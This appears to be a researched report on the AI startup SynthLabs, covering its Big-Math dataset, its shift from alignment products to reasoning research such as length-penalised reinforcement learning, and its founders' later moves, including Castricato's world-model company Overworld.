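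The team began with 643,374 problems from existing collections. Removing duplicates and damaged entries left 463,426. Filters for unsuitable types then flagged about 117,000 multiple-choice questions, 88,000 questions with several parts and 41,000 proofs. For each type, the team combined a search for patterns, such as options labelled A to D, with a prompt to Llama 3.1 70B. They checked 200 of the model's decisions at a time and revised the prompt until the model caught more than 98 percent of the problems it was meant to flag.

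The team also had to find wrong answers in the source data. For most of the collections, they ran Llama 3.1 8B on each problem 64 times, for a total of about 30 million attempts, and ran a model with 405 billion parameters on many of the same problems. They kept a problem if either model reached the listed answer at least once. The team admitted that this check can keep a wrong answer that results from a common mistake and can remove correct problems that were too hard for both models.

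To avoid losing all the multiple-choice questions, the team had the 405-billion-parameter model rewrite many of them. The model extracted the key facts, planned a new version, and wrote the question without the options. For example, a question that offered four possible areas for a triangle would now ask only for the area. The model then checked the rewrite for added or lost information, and checked the result once more. Nearly 89,000 rewrites passed. The team dropped those that neither model could solve and those that the 8-billion-parameter model always solved, then ran the earlier filters again, which left 47,010.

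Another 83,215 problems came from Orca-Math, a collection of grade-school problems written by AI. Language models had therefore written or rewritten just over half of Big-Math. SynthLabs had first planned to use synthetic data for alignment, and was now using it to teach models mathematics.

The 8-billion-parameter model solved more than a third of the problems in less than 20 percent of its attempts. Developers can use these solve rates to choose problems that suit their model, because a model learns little from problems that it always or never solves. Albalak and colleagues don't list a model trained on Big-Math among their contributions, so their evidence for its quality comes from the filtering and from an analysis of difficulty and subject matter.

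Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the approach behind the dataset, has become the dominant way to post-train reasoning models, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that the approach is appealing because a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run and is hard to game if it checks what the developer really wants. But good benchmark results don't always mean that the rewards taught the model anything. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that models in Alibaba's Qwen family improve on MATH even when the rewards are random or wrong.

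### From values to reasoning

SynthLabs' other 2025 papers with Stanford researchers were also about reasoning. In the January paper, Xiang and colleagues argued that models should learn the trial and error that textbook solutions leave out. In March, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* that models gain more from reinforcement learning if they already tend to check their work and backtrack. In June, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) reported in *Just Enough Thinking* that they had roughly halved the length of a model's reasoning by penalising extra words most heavily on easy problems. Seven of the January paper's 14 authors listed SynthLabs as an affiliation, compared with one of five in March (Lile) and two of seven in June (Lile and Chase Blagden). Castricato was not an author of either later paper.

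Between early 2024 and early 2025, the company's research moved from letting people with different wishes control the same model to problems with one right answer. The work on generative reward models links the two periods, because the team trained a model to judge preferences by rewarding reasoning that reached a known verdict. The papers don't explain the change, but the success of o1 and R1 is a likely reason, since it led much of the field to make the same change.

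The newer methods were of limited use for the service SynthLabs had first planned to sell. A program can check the answer to an equation, but it still takes a person or an AI judge to assess whether an airline's chatbot has been helpful and fair to a passenger.

The papers don't show whether SynthLabs had any revenue or customers, and they are a poor guide to its size. Seven people list SynthLabs as an affiliation across the seven papers, but some may have worked there part-time, and the company may have employed engineers or sales staff who never appeared on a paper.

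## The change of mission and Castricato's move to Overworld

In an interview that McNulty published on M12's website on 17 December 2024, Lile called SynthLabs "first and foremost a research lab". He said his ultimate aim was to build "the leading open science post-training research lab". This was a change from ten months earlier, when the founders had said they would sell businesses tools for aligning their models.

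### A new strategy or a new name

Lile told McNulty that post-training had always been complex and finicky, which had concentrated the expertise in a handful of large AI labs. He said it was also becoming more important, because models become "truly usable, steerable, and customized" in this phase. He added that it was starting to produce "system 2" thinking, psychology's term for slow, deliberate reasoning. He wanted SynthLabs to make its knowledge and tools available to everyone.

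Some of this was already in the launch plan. RLHF and RLAIF are both kinds of post-training, and the planned platform was meant to steer and customise models. The criticism of large labs also carried over, although Castricato had objected to their power to choose an AI's values and Lile was objecting to their hold on technical knowledge. Lile still talked about practical uses, describing SynthLabs as a way to solve "the last mile of applied problems" with technology that he and Castricato had developed at EleutherAI. SynthLabs and EleutherAI were still building shared infrastructure and doing open research together.

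But Lile did not mention customers or a product, whereas Castricato had explained at the launch, step by step, what a customer would do on the platform. When McNulty asked what he looked for in a strategic partner, Lile gave the example of his own investor, M12, and its parent, Microsoft. McNulty's introduction mentions an "AI alignment platform", but it relies on M12's announcement from March, so it is weak evidence that SynthLabs was still building one.

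Giving the tools to everyone would also have made it harder to earn money. At launch, SynthLabs planned to release only some of its software as open source, which would have let it charge for the rest. A company that gives away all its software can still charge for support or for running it. Lile did not say what SynthLabs would charge for.

His remarks were not a formal change of plan, however. When McNulty asked how he handled failure, he called SynthLabs a research lab to explain why he treated setbacks as useful data. His line about the leading post-training lab answered a question about his "ultimate vision". The interview also appeared on an investor's website, where a founder is unlikely to discuss a product that isn't selling.

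Even so, a change of strategy is more likely, because the company's research moved from people's values to mathematics during the same months.

Big-Math, released two months after the interview, was an example of "open science" in practice. Albalak and colleagues published the prompts they had used and their code for filtering and rewriting the problems, so other researchers could repeat or correct the work. They also released a separate set of questions, with a warning that they had not verified the answers.

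Free software packages on PyPI suggest the same. The account "nlile", which is probably Lile's, holds twelve packages. Besides persona-bench and genrm, they include "post-train", a post-training framework; "gradable", for reward signals; and "grpo", named after group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The page gives no dates, and two packages still have the default description from an empty project template, so some may only be reserved names.

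### Hiring and research in mid-2025

SynthLabs was still recruiting on 3 June 2025, when it posted a job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff* (2025), for AI researchers and engineers in San Jose, California. The advertisement described the company's mission as "scaling RL [reinforcement learning] post-training, synthetic reasoning, and aligned AI". Alignment was still part of the mission, but the advertisement offered a chance to do research and build post-training systems, and did not mention a product or business customers.

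The advertisement listed M12 and First Spark Ventures, the two firms that had led the seed round, as the company's funders. SynthLabs would have had good reason to name any other prominent investor it had by then. The advertisement has since expired, and it is unclear whether SynthLabs hired anyone.

One example of the work is *Just Enough Thinking*, which Lile and Blagden wrote with five Stanford researchers that month. Reasoning models often write far more than a problem needs. The paper cites two that produced more than 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, when asked to add 2 and 3. A fixed penalty on length would discourage this, but also the long reasoning that hard problems require.

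The team's solution was to let the model's own success rate set the penalty. During training, the model attempts each problem K times, and p is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. Each attempt then earns the reward

r = c − β · N · max(p, 1/K),

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, N is the number of tokens in the attempt, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An extra token therefore costs eight times as much on a problem the model always solves as on one it solves once in eight attempts. The 1/K term keeps a small penalty in place even when every attempt fails. The method adds almost no computing cost, because algorithms such as group relative policy optimization already need several attempts at each problem.

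Xiang and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters this way and tested it on three sets of mathematics problems. The model used 21 percent of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems. It used 5.35 times as many tokens per problem on the hardest 30 percent as on the easiest 30 percent. The starting model used 2.41 times as many.

The comparison with other ways of shortening answers is less reliable. The team did not have the resources to retrain those methods under the same conditions, so they used models released by other groups, which were trained on different data and with different settings. Some of the gaps in the results may come from those differences in training rather than from the penalty.

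This method has a clearer commercial use than most of SynthLabs' later research, since shorter answers make a model cheaper to run. But it needs problems with checkable answers, and the team tested it only on mathematics. The experiment was also small for a company that wanted to scale reinforcement learning. Two years earlier, Castricato's group at CarperAI had used PPO to train models more than ten times larger. The small scale is weak evidence about SynthLabs' finances, because most of the authors were at Stanford and it is unclear who paid for the computing.

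### Castricato and Overworld

Castricato was probably still at SynthLabs in February 2025. The Big-Math paper, by Albalak and colleagues, lists him there. Papers sometimes list where an author did the work rather than where he works now, but a footnote in this one marks Rafailov as a former SynthLabs researcher and does not mark Castricato.

Later that year Castricato co-founded Overworld, a Rhode Island startup first called Wayfarer Labs. It builds world models, AI systems that predict how an environment will change and respond to actions. He explained why in the Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (June 2026). He had begun to feel stuck in his eighth year of research on language models. He said that researchers had "passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM [large language model] research" and that only applications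 remained.

Lile had told McNulty almost the opposite in December 2024, saying that post-training was unlocking "even more fundamental capabilities". The two founders may have disagreed about where the field was going, or Castricato may have changed his mind later. Castricato was also discussing his own decision from the year before, and he now headed a company that competes with language models for investors' attention.

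Castricato's co-founder at Overworld, Shahbuland Matiana, who had also worked at Stability AI, gave a different account of the company's origins. In GamesBeat's *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system*, Matiana said he had wanted to recreate the experience of lucid dreams since he was a teenager. He and Castricato had done research together at university, and they decided the technology was ready when OpenAI's video generator Sora came out in 2024. The two accounts are compatible, but Matiana's suggests that Castricato was attracted to world models while he was still at SynthLabs, and not only disappointed with language models.

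The Associated Press also reported that Castricato quit his doctoral studies at Brown. His December 2023 biography had not said whether he finished the degree. It is unclear when he left. The Associated Press mentions his departure together with the founding of Overworld, but the biography already listed the doctorate among his past roles. He may have taken leave and gone back, or the news story may have combined two events that were years apart.

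Overworld's software generates a game world as the player moves through it. A neural network takes the previous frames of video and the player's inputs, then predicts the next frames. It does this without a conventional game engine, the program that normally stores a game's objects and rules. The model is meant to predict what lies behind any door the player tries, whereas in an ordinary game a door opens only if a developer has programmed it to.

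Overworld (2026) released an early version for researchers and developers on 20 January and warned that it fell short of the visual quality, stability and depth the company was aiming for. In the same announcement, the company said it had raised $4.5 million in a pre-seed round led by Kindred Ventures. According to GamesBeat, the next version, Waypoint 1.5, was trained on about 100 times as much data and could produce up to 60 frames a second on a home computer.

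Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs another world-model company, divides world models into renderers, which produce convincing images; simulators, which reproduce a world's physical structure; and planners, which choose what a robot or other agent should do. Overworld's product is closest to a renderer, although Castricato told the Associated Press that his company optimises "for interaction above anything else". An undated Hugging Face page for Wayfarer Labs also lists robotics among the company's interests, so the founders may have considered uses beyond games.

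At SynthLabs, Castricato had wanted companies to control their own language models. He carried a similar preference to Overworld, which presents local software as a way to keep virtual worlds "in the hands of those building them". However, people can also use Waypoint 1.5 through a hosted cloud service.

None of these accounts of Overworld mentions SynthLabs, and no known public source explains why Castricato left it. He was chief executive of Overworld by January 2026. He may have left SynthLabs before starting Overworld, or worked at both for a time, and he may still own shares in SynthLabs.

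### The other founders and the researchers

Francis deSouza took a full-time job elsewhere before Castricato did. He joined Google in January 2025, according to his official Google Cloud biography, *Francis deSouza*. The biography describes SynthLabs as "an AI alignment company" that he co-founded and does not mention a continuing role. In the interview a month before deSouza joined Google, Lile talked about his work with Castricato but did not mention deSouza.

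CRN's *Google Cloud Hires Tech Superstar Francis DeSouza As New COO* listed three companies that deSouza was then advising, and SynthLabs was not among them. This adds to the evidence that his role there was short or limited. CRN also wrote that he co-founded SynthLabs in 2023. That supports 2023 as the company's founding year, but it is hard to reconcile with M12's statement in March 2024 that he "will be joining". CRN could not reach deSouza for comment, and may have mistaken the company's founding year for the year he became involved.

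DeSouza has run Scale AI since August 2026. His speaker page on the website of HumanX, a technology conference, *Francis deSouza*, still lists his Google Cloud post beside an advertisement for the conference's March 2027 event. Such pages can stay online for months after someone changes jobs, so they are poor evidence of anyone's current position.

Lile is the only one of the three founders with no known later job. The latest source for his role as chief executive is the December 2024 interview, and the latest for his affiliation with SynthLabs is the June 2025 paper. He may well still run the company, but there is no direct evidence of this from 2026.

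The researchers' later careers are also unclear. By February 2025 Rafailov had left SynthLabs and was working at Stanford, and a June paper by Xiang and colleagues also listed him there. Blagden was still at SynthLabs that month. The Big-Math paper is the last dated record of work at the company by Alon Albalak and Duy Phung, its first two authors, and by Dakota Mahan. Their absence from the June paper is not evidence that they had left, since only two people from SynthLabs worked on it.

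### SynthLabs in 2026

The only dated trace of SynthLabs' own work from 2026 is the Big-Math collection, which was still on Hugging Face under the company's name in May. The page for the Big-Math dataset, by Albalak and colleagues, showed about 5,570 downloads, which Hugging Face normally counts over the previous month, so researchers were still using the data more than a year after its release. But a dataset can stay online without staff to maintain it, so this is weak evidence about the company itself.

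There is no known SynthLabs paper from after June 2025, and no known report of a new product, a second funding round, a sale or a closure. The company could have stopped operating, or it could be doing private work for customers or unpublished research. US startups do not have to publish accounts, and small ones often close or change direction without announcing it. A state company register could show whether SynthLabs still exists as a legal entity, but not whether anyone still works there.
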